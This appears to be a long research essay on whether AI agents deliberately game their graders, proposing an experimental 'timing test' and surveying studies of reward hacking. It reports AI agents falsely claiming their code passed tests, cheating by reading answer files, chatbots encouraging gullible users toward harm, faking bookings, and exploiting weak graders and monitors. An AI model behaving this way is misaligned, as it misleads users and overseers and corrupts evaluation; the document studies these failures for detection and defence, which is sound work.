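In most accounts, intent is only one part of manipulation. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four: whether the system has an incentive to influence people, whether it intends to, whether it does so covertly, and whether it causes harm. These criteria concern influence on people, and they apply unevenly to graders. Every scored agent has the incentive, because its developer built it in. There is clearly harm if a broken repair passes. Covertness is harder to apply, because it concerns what a person fails to notice, and a grader may be a short program. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user's beliefs, emotions or decisions toward a hidden objective. A false report could meet that definition if it goes to a human reviewer, but not if it goes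 to a program that searches for the word "passed".

The timing test bears on the second ingredient, intent. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends a behavior if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the behavior affects some objective. They want to separate a systematic pattern from an accident, and say they make no claim about minds or moral status. *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023) used this account to explain what the law should mean by techniques used "purposefully", and stressed that a system can have such intent without reasoning as people do.

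On a generous reading, a positive timing test would be enough to show intent. An agent that makes 2 false claims in one condition and 38 in the other shows a systematic pattern that can be understood as planning. But "can be understood as" also covers an agent that does no planning at all, and Carroll and colleagues acknowledge that there is no agreement on how to measure intent or how much of it should count. They consider leaving intent out of the definition, which would make it easier to apply but would also cover a system that does something manipulative once while trying actions at random. That objection is weaker against a timing test, which requires the behavior to recur under the right conditions.

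### A plan, a habit or an imitation

At least three different histories could explain the coding agent's record. One is planning, in which the agent works out that the grader cannot check the claim and makes it to get a better mark.

The agent may instead have a habit that training rewarded. Training strengthens whatever earns high marks. If false claims of testing earned high marks when there was no log and low marks when there was one, training could produce an agent that writes "all tests pass" whenever its instructions mention no log. Such an agent need not represent the grader or the mark, just as the first CoinRun agent did not need to care about coins. Carroll and colleagues describe a possible example in language models, which often sound authoritative when they are wrong. This may be because people who rated answers during training mistook confidence for accuracy.

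The third possibility is imitation. Language models first learn by predicting text that people wrote, and Carroll and colleagues consider this the simplest way for a model to pick up manipulative behavior. If programmers tend to exaggerate how much they tested when nobody will see the results, a model that continues reports in a programmer's style may do the same.

The false claims may fit the grader's blind spot because the agent planned them that way, because training shaped a habit that fits it, or because the agent is imitating text whose writers fitted their claims to it. A timing test can detect the fit but can't show which of these produced it. To find out, a developer would have to change the situation so that simple versions of the three explanations predict different false claims. The table lists those predictions for repairs without a log.

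| Change | Plan | Trained habit | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The repair passes whatever the report says | Fall | Stay | Stay |
| The grader marks down confident reports, and the agent knows it | Fall | Stay | Stay |
| The grader can replay the agent's whole session, a kind of check that never occurred in training | Fall | Stay | Fall only if people would be more careful too |
| The developer tests an earlier version of the model, from before any training with graders | Either | No pattern yet | Same pattern already |

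These predictions are a proposal, and real agents may not fit neatly into one category. A model could learn a pattern from people, have it strengthened by training, and later reason its way to the same claim. A habit can also be broad. If training used hundreds of different graders, the most reliable way to score well might have been to claim whatever the current grader could not check. To do this, an agent would need some representation of what each grader can see, and its habit would be hard to distinguish from a plan.

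### Does the difference matter?

For much of a developer's work, the agent's intent doesn't matter. If 38 in 100 unverified reports contain a false claim, the developer should stop relying on unverified reports, whatever the cause. Similarly, auditors can use Chang and colleagues' ranking to decide where to look first without knowing why anyone exaggerated.

The law partly supports this view. Carroll and colleagues point out that the United Kingdom, unlike the United States, does not require intent for market manipulation. According to Abrantes-Metz and colleagues, US rules have also extended to reckless conduct since the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010. One reason to require intent is to protect people from being punished for accidents. A developer who attaches a test log to every repair is not punishing anyone, and so can act on weaker evidence. Carroll and colleagues likewise favor taking precautions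 before anyone has settled how to measure manipulation.

The difference matters when the developer wants to predict what the agent will do next. Suppose the developer attaches a log to every repair, and an agent with a narrow habit and a planning agent both now make 2 false claims in 100 about their tests. For the agent with the habit, the problem is largely over. But the planning agent may start to claim falsely that it has checked the code for security flaws, which the log does not cover. A developer who counted only claims about tests could not tell the two agents apart.

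Further training raises the same issue. If the developer penalizes false claims about testing, a habit of making them because they scored well should weaken. A planning agent might learn only which claims get caught. If the model makes false claims by imitating people, they could fade from its reports on code but persist in other writing, such as research summaries, where it learned from different people.

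Someone who holds that only the disposition matters still has to say what the disposition is. "Makes false claims about tests when there is no log" and "makes whatever false claims the grader cannot check" both describe the 200 repairs, but only the second gives the developer much reason to worry about a grader that reads essays.

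## How to run the test on reward models and graders

To find out whether an agent exploits whatever its grader cannot check, a developer has to vary what the grader can check. In one possible design, the developer measures how easily the grader's score moves and then varies this at random. Reviewers who don't know the condition label the agent's attempts to push the score, and the developer repeats the experiment with a score that does not count. No published study appears to have carried out all of these steps.

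Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) came closest to running a timing test in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They trained copies of the same model on invented documents about what its grader rewarded and what its developers wanted. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leaders wanted honesty, and another learned the reverse. When they did this with a version of OpenAI's o3 model from late in its training, the first copy broke an explicit promise in 87% of runs and the second in 9%. A timing test would vary how easily the agent thinks it can sway the grader, rather than what it thinks the grader rewards.

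*Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) reports how often five models cheated in text-based games as the experimenters changed features of the games, such as how hard it was to cheat. Most models cheated more on harder tasks, which is another reason to control for difficulty. None of the experiments the paper lists varied whether the score counted.

### Step 1: Measure malleability

The developer first needs to know how far a push moves the grader. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Inside the Unfair Judge*, give a usable definition. Let x be a question with its answer, s the grader's score, and T an edit that changes the presentation of the answer but not its facts or logic. For an unbiased grader,

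E[s(T(x))] = E[s(x)],

so the average score is the same before and after the edit. Any systematic gap between the two sides measures malleability.

Xu and colleagues made seven kinds of edit to answers to 4,500 questions, and seven language models graded the results from 1 to 10. With Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, a note saying the answer had been "carefully revised and professionally refined" raised the score by an average of 0.78 points. A note that most reviewers had found the answer unhelpful lowered it by 1.56. A note that most had found it helpful also lowered it, by 0.46, so an agent that added this note to raise its score would have lowered it instead.

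Only edits that raise the score matter for the timing test, because the agent's goal is a higher score. The average gain from the five kinds of edit that tend to raise scores was 0.24 points with Llama-3.1-8B and 0.02 with GPT-4.1, a larger OpenAI model. Malleability also depended on the task. The note about careful revision added 0.41 points on grade-school math problems and 1.15 on graduate-level science questions. A developer should therefore measure malleability on the tasks the agent will face in the test.

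A grader's accuracy is a poor substitute for this measurement. In *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) started with pairs of answers that people had ranked. For most kinds of edit, they rewrote the pair so that a superficial feature, such as a confident tone, favored the worse answer. A stronger model then checked that the better answer was still better. Across 18 graders and reward models, the edits reversed 10.2% to 42.4% of verdicts that had been correct. Two of the reward models were almost equally accurate on the original pairs, at 83.1% and 83.0%, yet the edits reversed 23.3% of the first model's correct verdicts and 11.4% of the second's. When the edit only made the worse answer sound more confident, the figures were 20.7% and 6.3%.

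Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, measured a cruder kind of malleability by submitting empty answers to math problems, such as a single opening brace, and counting how often graders marked them correct. One grader accepted the brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the model it was developed from. The grader that accepted the brace more often was also more accurate on ordinary answers.

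A grader's weakness matters only if the agent finds it. Lyu and colleagues multiplied each empty answer's acceptance rate by how often the agent produced it before training. In all 12 main runs where training led to exploitation, the agent first exploited the answer with the highest product. The acceptance rate alone identified that answer in 6 of the 12. For the timing test, this suggests collecting pushes from the agent's own trial runs and measuring how much they change the grader's output. A grader may reject false claims of testing but accept fake citations, and its weakness to fake citations is irrelevant if the agent never cites anything.

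It is hard to edit an answer without changing its quality. Suppose a hesitant report full of typos scores 5. The developer asks a language model to make it sound confident and change nothing else, and the new version scores 6.5. But the model has also fixed the typos, so the developer cannot attribute the whole 1.5-point increase to confidence.

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) solves this by rewriting twice. The developer asks the model to make the confident version hesitant again. This third version still has no typos and scores 5.5. Comparing the two rewritten versions gives an effect of 1 point for confidence. Reber and colleagues prove that the method is right on average under two assumptions. The accidental changes must not depend on the direction of the rewrite, and their effect on the score must simply add to the effect of the feature under study. The first assumption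 would fail if the model fixed typos only when making a report more confident.

A panel of stronger graders provides a further check. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei et al., 2026) compared cheaper graders with a panel of three leading models from different companies. The graders checked each answer against a list of requirements. On medical answers, GPT-4o-mini marked a requirement as met when the panel considered it unmet in 10.3% of its verdicts, compared with 4.8% for GPT-OSS-120B. On science answers, the figures were 19.8% and 5.5%.

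The developer can then define malleability as the change in the grader's average score minus the change in the panel's. If a false claim of testing raises the grader's score from 6 to 8 and the panel's from 6 to 6.2, malleability is 1.8 points. However, the panel's score may have risen only because the panel shares the grader's weakness, which Mahmoud and colleagues acknowledge is possible for their own panel. In that case the true figure is 2, so people should grade a sample as well.

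The developer makes all these edits, so the estimate does not depend on when the agent chose to push.

### Step 2: Vary malleability at random

The developer now runs the agent several times on each repair and randomly assigns each run a malleable or firm grader. Every repair appears in both conditions, so difficult repairs cannot be concentrated in one of them.

The instructions in the two conditions should differ as little as possible. For instance, the developer could tell the agent in both conditions that an independent program will test its code and store the results, and change only whether the grader receives the results. Both conditions then mention testing and create a record that could contradict the agent.

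The agent also has to believe what it reads. Højmark and colleagues avoided stating their facts in the prompt because a model would probably not have believed many of them. These were false and implausible, such as a decree from OpenAI's leaders about how to write loops. A capable model might also recognize such a statement as a test and do what it thinks the testers want. In one of their examples, a model decided that a stated grader preference was a trap and sided with OpenAI's leaders.

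A statement about a test log is true and unremarkable, so the agent should be less likely to disbelieve it, but may still suspect a test. Alternatively, the agent could submit a few practice reports and see their marks. This shows it how the grader behaves without any announcement, but may also teach it to push the grader. Training the agent on documents, as Højmark and colleagues did, avoids both problems but takes more resources and could change the agent in other ways.

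Whichever method the developer chooses, it is worth checking whether it worked by showing other copies of the agent the same instructions and asking them what mark a report with a false claim of testing would get. If they predict 8 when the grader cannot see the results and 6 when it can, they have noticed the difference. If they predict 7 both times, finding no difference in the agents' behavior in the main experiment would not be evidence about their motives. Using separate copies avoids alerting the agents in the main experiment.

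Højmark and colleagues also included comparisons that left the grader out, such as users' preferences against the requirements of an invented European law, to check whether the model had become more responsive to any authority. The equivalent here is to vary whether a colleague who has no say in the grade sees the test results. If the agent makes fewer false claims whenever anybody will see the results, it is avoiding contradiction in general and may not be trying to improve its grade.

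### Step 3: Label the pushes blind

Next, reviewers decide which reports contain a push by comparing the agent's claims with its tool records, without knowing whether the grader was malleable. The developer should give them only the report, the code and the tool records, because the instructions and the agent's written reasoning could reveal which kind of grader the agent had.

Blind review matters because biased labels can create a difference between conditions where none exists. Suppose the agent makes false claims in 20% of runs in both conditions. If reviewers know which runs had the malleable grader and check them more carefully, catching every false claim there but only half of those in the other condition, they will report 20% for the malleable grader and 10% for the other. Errors that affect both conditions equally distort the result less. If reviewers miss a fifth of the false claims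 in each condition, a true difference of 12 percentage points shrinks to 9.6.

Reviewers should label pushes separately from the quality of the work, since an agent can fix the code properly and still lie about testing it. *LifeVal* (2026), a benchmark of everyday consumer tasks, uses one grader to decide whether the agent completed the task and another to look for cheating, and the score becomes zero if the second finds any. For a timing test, the developer should keep both results, because a zero alone doesn't show whether the agent cheated on work that would have passed anyway.

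A grader's mistake does not always mean that the agent pushed the grader. Mahmoud and colleagues classified more than 53,000 requirements that graders had wrongly credited and found that 36% of them had been only partly met. An agent that does half of what someone asked and reports it accurately has not pushed the grader, even if the grader carelessly gives it full marks.

A program can do much of the labeling if people check a sample. Lyu and colleagues used a program to decide whether math answers were correct, and it agreed with a blind hand check on 195 of 200 answers. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of problems in AI evaluation, recommends that studies of reward hacking state their rule for what counts as an exploit. They should also report the number of independent runs, whether the agent could inspect the tests, and whether the behavior continues after someone closes the loophole.

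### Step 4: Vary whether the score counts

To check that the agent is after the mark, the developer tells it in half of the runs that its repair has already passed and that nobody will use the score. Crossing this with malleability gives four conditions. Suppose the results are as follows:

| Share of runs with a push | Firm grader | Malleable grader | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score counts | 10% | 22% | 12 points |
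| Score does not count | 9% | 11% | 2 points |
| Difference | 1 point | 11 points | 10 points |

Malleability raises the rate of pushes by 12 points when the score counts and by 2 when it does not. The 10-point gap between these increases is the *difference of differences*, which measures how much of the agent's response to malleability depends on having something to gain.

A regression gives the same result and makes it easier to add other variables. Let M be 1 when the grader is malleable and 0 when it is firm, and let C be 1 when the score counts and 0 when it does not. The model is

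share of runs with a push = a + bM + cC + d(M × C).

In the example, a is 9%, the rate when the grader is firm and nothing depends on the score. These cases are probably honest mistakes or stock phrases. The coefficient b is 2 points, the effect of a malleable grader when nothing depends on the score. It would be large if the agent habitually claimed success whenever the instructions described a weak grader. The coefficient c is 1 point, the effect of making something depend on the score when the grader is firm. It might be large if pressure made the agent careless.

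The coefficient d, the difference of differences, is 10 points. An agent that plans its false claims to get a pass should have a large d, but so could an agent with a trained habit triggered by phrases such as "this will be graded".

To allow for difficulty, the developer can replace the constant a with a separate one for each repair. It also helps to check that the result holds for ratios as well as differences. If pushes rose from 2% to 4% when the score did not count and from 10% to 20% when it did, d would be 8 points, even though malleability doubled the rate in both cases. In the main example, the rate rises by a factor of 2.2 when the score counts and 1.2 when it does not, so the agent responds more strongly to malleability when the score counts, whether the response is measured as a difference or a ratio.

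If agents don't believe the statement that the score does not count, d will be too small. For example, if a third of the agents given that statement behave as though the score counts, their pushes raise the bottom row of the table to about 9.3% and 14.7%, and d falls from 10 points to 6.7.

### How many runs the test needs

To compare two rates, p₁ and p₂, the developer needs roughly

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

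runs in each condition. The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% chance of finding a difference when there is none, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting a real one (its *power*). To tell 10% from 16%, the sum in square brackets is 0.09 + 0.1344 = 0.2244 and the squared difference is 0.0036, so n is about 490. A difference as large as the one between 10% and 22% needs only about 140 runs per condition.

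The difference of differences needs more runs because it combines four uncertain rates. For the rates in the table, the developer would need about 350 runs in each of the four conditions, or 1,400 in total. Even then, the 95% confidence interval around the 10-point estimate would be about 3 to 17 points. If malleability raised pushes from 10% to 16% when the score counted and had no effect otherwise, the test would need about 880 runs per condition, or more than 3,500 in total.

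This is affordable for short tasks, such as repairing a function, but much less so for long ones. In ResearchGym, a benchmark in which agents try to improve on published AI research, each run has a budget of at least $10, so 1,400 runs could cost $14,000.

### What carries over from markets

The basic comparison is the same as in a market, but the developer has to find substitutes for several kinds of evidence that prices and trades provide.

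| In a market | With a grader |
|---|---|
| Price impact | How far edits that leave quality unchanged move the mark, compared with the panel's |
| Busy and thin closes | Firm and malleable conditions, assigned at random |
| Days when no payoff depends on the price | Runs in which the score does not count |
| The strike price of an option | The pass mark |
| Reversal after a push | A lower mark when the panel grades the work again |
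| A losing trade | Effort taken away from the task |

The pass mark works like a strike price because the payoff changes abruptly there, so an agent that wants to pass should push most often when its work falls just short. To test this, the panel has to grade the code without reading the agent's claims about it. The agent also needs a fair idea of how good its own work is, because an agent that always expects to fail would push however good its work was.

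The developer has to regrade the work instead of using reversal. Mahmoud and colleagues offer a suitable measure for agents in training. It is the share of requirements the grader has newly credited since the last check that all three panel members reject, weighted by importance. If the grader newly credits 20 equally important requirements and the panel unanimously rejects 8, the rate is 40%. One panel member can clear a requirement by dissenting, so the measure probably understates the problem.

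Regrading by the same list of requirements can miss pushes that satisfy the list. In one of their experiments, the panel usually preferred the trained model's answers when grading by the list, but the original model's when judging freely. A developer should therefore have the panel grade the work both with and without the list.

The developer can record how the agent divides its time instead of looking for losing trades. Suppose the agent spends 10% of its steps on the report under a firm grader and 40% under a malleable one, and its repairs get worse. It has given up quality for a better-looking report, much as Amaranth accepted losses on its futures. But an agent may also write a longer explanation in good faith if it expects a reader without test results, so extra effort on the report is suspicious only if the report misleads.

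### Reward models

Reward models are harder to test because they are usually fixed within a run. Share prices are easier to move at some hours than at others, but a reward model gives the same answer the same score at any time. The agent also never sees the reward model, and learns what scores well through thousands of small adjustments during training.

The developer can instead compare training runs. One option is to train copies of the same agent with two reward models that are equally accurate but differ in malleability, such as the pair Zhou and colleagues found. However, the two models may also differ in other ways that affect training. A cleaner method is to keep the same reward model and block a single weakness. Lyu and colleagues did this with graders in four of their runs, adding a rule that rejected one kind of empty answer and changing nothing else.

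Pivotality also works differently in training. In a common method called group relative policy optimization, the agent writes several answers to each problem, and training reinforces each answer according to how far its score exceeds the group's average. If the grader accepts a fraction q of eight answers, an accepted answer receives a boost of

√(7(1 − q)/(8q)).

An accepted answer gets a boost of about 2.5 if it is the only one of the eight accepted, and about 0.35 if seven are. A push therefore earns the largest boost on hard problems, where honest attempts usually fail. Lyu and colleagues saw exploitation only on hard problems, so a developer who tested only easy ones could wrongly conclude that a malleable reward model was harmless.

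Comparing training runs shows what an agent learns from a reward model, but not whether the agent considers the evaluator when it decides what to write. To test that, the developer can run the trained agent through the four conditions with an ordinary grader whose malleability the agent can perceive.

### The limits of rerunning an agent

The developer can run the same repair in all four conditions, provided the agent keeps no memory of the other runs. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, agents that kept their memory between games tended to go on cheating once they had started.

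Even without shared memory, 1,400 runs of one agent are not independent, because some repairs tempt every copy to bluff. If the developer assigns each repair to only one condition and runs it ten times, and the correlation between runs of the same repair is 0.1, the required number of runs rises by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, from 490 per condition to about 930. Using every repair in all conditions removes much of this problem, since a tempting repair then raises the bluffing rate in each of them. Repairs may still differ in how strongly the agent responds to malleability, so running 350 repairs once per condition is better than running 35 repairs ten times per condition.

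To judge a training method, the developer also needs several separately trained models, which is expensive. Lyu and colleagues repeated their main training setups with three random seeds, while Mahmoud and colleagues could afford only one run per setup.

A weak agent may pass the test because it does not notice that the grader is malleable. In *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (2026), a small 1.5-billion-parameter model showed little ability to predict what its evaluator would accept, and it cheated in only about 8% of cases. Visible cheating appeared only in models that could partly predict the evaluator's response. Finding no effect in a small model therefore does not show that a larger version will behave the same way.

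The result also applies only to the kind of task tested. Højmark and colleagues treat sensitivity to graders as a property of a model in a particular setting, since a model may reason about graders when it writes code but not in ordinary conversation.

### Reading transcripts for intent

An easier way to look for intent is to read what the agent wrote and did. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) used a second agent, running on GPT-5, to audit the agents that took its benchmark. The auditor first checks that the claimed results come from real computations and that nobody has altered the grading scripts. In its last phase, "Analyze Agent Intent", it looks for signs that the agent covered up failures or talked about modifying the evaluation. It then labels the run as a pass, suspicious, or needing review. The last label is meant for cases such as honest errors of method.

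The auditor passed 15 runs, marked 15 as suspicious and flagged 16 for review. The researchers had altered six of these runs to test the auditor, planting cheating in some. People checked the suspicious runs and found genuine cheating in every one, including invented results and results copied from other runs. The researchers accept that the auditor may have missed some cheating. Auditing cost about 59 cents per run.

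Unlike a timing test, the audit can catch cheating in a single run. An invented result with no computation behind it is strong evidence by itself, whatever the grader could see. But the phase on intent depends largely on what the agent says, and agents sometimes act on the grader without mentioning it. In tests that Højmark and colleagues designed to reveal interest in the grader, two versions of o3 reasoned about the grader in 30% to 32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39% to 42%. Training can also make cheating harder to spot. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026) found that monitors caught a smaller share of the cheating by models trained to follow a set of principles.

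An auditor of this kind could also label the pushes in step 3, as long as it does not see the condition and skips the phase on intent, because the experiment should supply that evidence separately. After the labeling, the developer can read the agent's reasoning in all four conditions. If the agent writes about what the grader can check, and does so mainly when the score counts and the grader is malleable, the transcripts support the timing result. If it never mentions the grader but the difference of differences is still 10 points, the developer has found a pattern that an audit of the agent's statements would have missed.

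## What AI systems have been seen to do

### Chatbots that learned whom to encourage

Companies can collect users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of a chatbot for free, which makes the ratings attractive for training. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) reports an early experiment on what a model learns from such ratings. The researchers simulated the users with other language models and trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, over several rounds. In each round, the simulated users talked to the chatbot and rated its answers, and training then made the highly rated answers more likely.

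In one setting, the chatbot acted as a therapist for users who wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs. Some users, whom Williams and colleagues call gameable, gave a thumbs-up when the chatbot encouraged them, while the others preferred sound advice. Each conversation included a short description of the user, with hints that gameable users were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot and that the others were independent. After training, the chatbot encouraged the gameable users and gave everyone else suitable advice. It learned this even when only 2% of users were gameable.

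Such a small minority is enough because a model that can tell users apart loses no ratings from the majority. Of 1,000 conversations, 20 are with gameable users. A chatbot that encouraged everybody would gain ratings in those 20 but could lose ratings in the other 980. A chatbot that encouraged users only in those 20 would get those gains without losing ratings elsewhere, so training favors it.

The result resembles a positive timing test. The users are the evaluator, their ratings are malleable only in some conversations, and the model pushes users in those. When Williams and colleagues gave one trained model two conversations that differed only in the user's character, its advice changed. But training had rewarded encouraging users who fit a certain description, so the model may have linked the description to the response without representing ratings. The targeting also appeared when the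 descriptions did not call anyone gullible, which suggests that any reliable cue would be enough.

The model's written reasoning is inconclusive evidence of its intent. In it, the model almost always justified encouraging a gameable user by appealing to that user's well-being, although the training had not involved written reasoning. Williams and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and caution that such text may not reflect how a model reached its answer.

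In another setting, no user could see that the chatbot's booking tool had failed, so all users were malleable in the same way. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking. When the researchers used a second model to filter problematic conversations out of the training data, the chatbot learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in this weather. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language often missed these changes. With 2% of users gameable, the therapy chatbot scored about the same as the original model, because tests that average over many ordinary prompts rarely include the cues that trigger the behavior.

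A model's behavior can come to depend on how malleable its evaluator is through *selection by training* or *choice within a run*. In selection by training, answers that happen to sway the evaluator earn more reward and so become more common. In choice within a run, a model that has finished training acts differently because of what it has learned about its evaluator. The therapy experiment is evidence of selection by training because, although the trained chatbot treats users differently from one conversation to the next, training had already rewarded those differences.

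### Training with a weak grader

Williams and colleagues expected paid raters to be harder to game than users, since a model usually has no information about the individual rater and so cannot target that person's weaknesses. Later work has shown that a model does not need this information to game an evaluator that has the same weakness every time.

Mahmoud and colleagues trained copies of a small model to answer medical and science questions. GPT-4o-mini graded some copies, and the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B graded the others. Every 25 training steps, the researchers measured how much of the newly awarded credit was undeserved, meaning that all three members of their panel rejected it.

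| Undeserved share of new credit | Trained with GPT-4o-mini | Trained with GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Medical questions | Rose from 39% to 65% | 15–21%, with no upward trend |
| Science questions | Rose from 63% to 75% | 19–28%, with no upward trend |

Some of the rise under GPT-4o-mini could have happened without the model learning to exploit anything. Once a model has met the requirements it can meet honestly, it can gain little more credit except through the grader's mistakes, so those mistakes account for a larger share of new credit. But the marks GPT-4o-mini gave kept rising after the panel's had leveled off, which is harder to explain unless the model was learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini overrates.

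Results on HealthBench, a separate medical test, support that reading. The model trained with GPT-4o-mini scored best at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its improvement by step 450, while the model trained with GPT-OSS-120B was still improving at the end. Larger models trained with GPT-4o-mini on the medical questions showed a similar rise in undeserved credit.

The grader, GPT-4o-mini, made more mistakes as training went on, but the kinds of mistake hardly changed. It still credited half-met requirements, unstated claims and answers that were merely on the right topic, in about the same proportions as before. The trained model seems to have drifted gradually toward whatever the grader overrates, and there is no sign that it discovered a trick and switched to it. As with any comparison between training runs, this doesn't show whether the trained model would respond to a change of grader.

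*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows in a smaller experiment how far such a drift can go. The experiment used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic checker decides which answers to reward. A very small language model was asked to replace a sequence of digits according to given rules, but the checker read only the last two digits. Every prompt included a hint that was correct only in its last two digits, so an answer copied from the hint would always pass.

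The researchers first trained the model on examples of which 30% were correct, 30% were wrong but would pass the checker, and 40% were wrong and would fail. Then they trained it for 20 rounds on the checker's verdicts. Over those rounds, the checker accepted more of the model's answers even though fewer were correct. By the end, it accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to new prompts, although only 2.2% were correct.

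To see how both can happen at once, let p be the share of answers that the checker accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are wrong. If the checker never rejects a correct answer, the share of correct answers is p(1 − q). Training on the verdicts raises p, but it does nothing to hold q down. For small changes, correctness falls whenever

p × (rise in q) > (1 − q) × (rise in p).

Suppose the checker accepts 60% of answers and half of those are wrong, so 30% of all answers are correct. If acceptance rises to 70% and the wrong share of accepted answers rises to 60%, only 28% of all answers are correct. In the experiment, q ended at about 98%. The process can also reinforce itself, because wrong answers that the checker accepts receive more of the reward as they become more common.

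Moya and colleagues prove that no monitor could detect this from the training record alone, because the answers, verdicts and model parameters would look the same if every accepted answer were correct. The remedy, as with the Medicare reports, is to check some cases against the truth. When the researchers checked a quarter of the accepted answers and used the results to correct the training, 95.2% of the final answers were correct.

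The experiment provides strong evidence of selection but almost no evidence about choice, because malleability never varied: the hint was in every prompt and the checker always had the same blind spot. A model that copied hints with no notion of a checker would have produced the same numbers.

### Which weaknesses training finds

Researchers have also varied how reliably a trigger fools a checker. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) describes an experiment by Egashira and colleagues in which a checker for arithmetic problems accepted wrong answers that contained a certain trigger. With a sound checker, the trained model solved 85.6% of the problems on the first attempt. When the word "python" was enough to pass, it solved 0.6%. When a trigger worked only half of the time, the model did not learn to exploit it, because the advantage was too small.

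Here, the training process is what responds to malleability. The damage depended on how much an answer gained from the trigger and how often the model already produced it, much as in Lyu and colleagues' experiments with empty answers. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of checkers' errors and similarly concluded that random errors mostly slow learning, whereas an error that a model can learn to trigger may ruin training even if it was rare at the start. Developers can therefore expect training to reinforce behavior that triggers a grader's consistent errors, but not its inconsistent ones.

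Training can also produce a market manipulator. In *Learning to Manipulate a Financial Benchmark*, Shearer and Rauterberg (2022) simulated a market with a benchmark calculated from trades. One trader had outside holdings whose value moved with the benchmark, while the others had no stake in it and followed simple rules. In some versions, the trader with the holdings developed its strategy through deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network learns by trial and error. According to *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025), the training rewarded profit, and the trader learned to manipulate the benchmark.

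The trained trader did worse in the market than it would have done without manipulating, but it gained much more through the benchmark. Amaranth's natural gas trades had the same pattern, and in both cases the market losses are evidence of an attempt to move the benchmark. However, the researchers gave the trader holdings tied to the benchmark and trained it on the profit from them, so the result shows that training can produce manipulation when it is profitable. A timing test would need to run the trained trader in thin and busy markets, with and without those holdings, which would be easy to arrange in a simulation.

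### Harder tasks and better-hidden answers

In the remaining experiments the models' training was over, so differences between conditions reflect how the agents responded to their situation. (That response could still be a plan, a trained habit or an imitation of people.)

The agents in *Hack-Verifiable Environments* played games on a simulated computer whose files offered ways to cheat. In Wordle, where the player guesses a five-letter word, an agent could read the secret word in a file or exploit a bug that completed short guesses with letters from the secret word. Cutting the guesses from six to two was one of the changes that made honest play harder and cheating more common.

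Another experiment varied how hard it was to cheat. At the easiest of six levels, the instructions told the agent where to find the file with the answer. At the hardest, the file was encrypted and surrounded by decoys. The five models cheated less as the answer became harder to reach. Two of them cheated in every run at the easiest level and never at any other.

Neither change affected malleability, since guessing the secret word always won. Allowing fewer guesses reduced the chance of an honest win, so an agent had more to gain by cheating, just as it has more to gain by nudging a result that is close to the pass mark. Hiding the file made cheating harder. An agent that weighed the benefit of cheating against its difficulty would respond to both changes as these models did. But so would an agent that searches its surroundings when it gets stuck and uses whatever it finds. The two models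 that cheated only when they knew the file's location fit this second explanation better, although they may also have taken the directions as permission.

The researchers raised the stakes with prompts that promised rewards for winning and punishment for losing, and with others that threatened to replace the agent if it failed. These prompts made little difference overall, and the Claude and Gemini models cheated less under pressure. Agents that were simply weighing costs and benefits should have cheated more when the stakes were higher, so this result counts against that explanation, unless the models did not believe the threats. Instructions that forbade cheating reduced it in every model but did not eliminate it.

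### Nine agents and a reminder

*CheatBench* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents opportunities to cheat in ten kinds of work. In one task, the agent must work out where a photograph was taken, and the image's metadata points to a file of coordinates. Trying to read the file counts as cheating, but noticing the pointer does not. Grok 4.7 had the highest average cheating score across the ten kinds of work, at 77.9%, and Claude Opus 5.5 had the lowest, at 11.2%.

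Those averages combine very different rates across tasks. GPT-6 Astra cheated in every run of some tedious calculation tasks and in none of the drawing or software tasks. Claude Fable 5.1 cheated in every run of the office work but in only 2% of the board games. A developer could not have predicted how either agent would behave in one kind of work from how it behaved in another.

In several tasks, an honest answer had almost no chance of passing. The checker for the photographs accepted only places near a random point unrelated to where they were taken. This gives an agent a strong reason to look for another way to pass, but the planted answer worked every time, so there is no firm condition for comparison.

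Some work has compared agents' estimates of the probability of uncertain events with and without knowledge of the user's opinion or investments. With that knowledge, the estimates moved between 9% and 35% of the possible distance toward what the user would like to hear. This comparison varies whether an agent knows which answer would please the user, whereas a timing test would vary whether pleasing the user could change the agent's grade.

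Phan and colleagues also added a short reminder to the instructions of four agents. One version told the agent to solve the problem itself and submit its own work, and the other said "Don't cheat!"

| Average cheating score | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Claude Fable 5.1 | Muse Spark 1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reminder | 47.4% | 74.9% | 46.0% | 36.7% |
| "Own work" reminder | 4.2% | 79.6% | 16.3% | 22.0% |
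| "Don't cheat!" | 2.8% | 58.9% | 13.1% | 17.0% |

The reminders did not change the files or checkers, so actual malleability stayed the same. The large drop for GPT-6 Astra therefore suggests that this agent responds to what it thinks the user allows. But Phan and colleagues point out that an explicit ban also suggests that someone may be checking for violations. A reminder may also lower believed malleability, and the experiment cannot separate the two effects.

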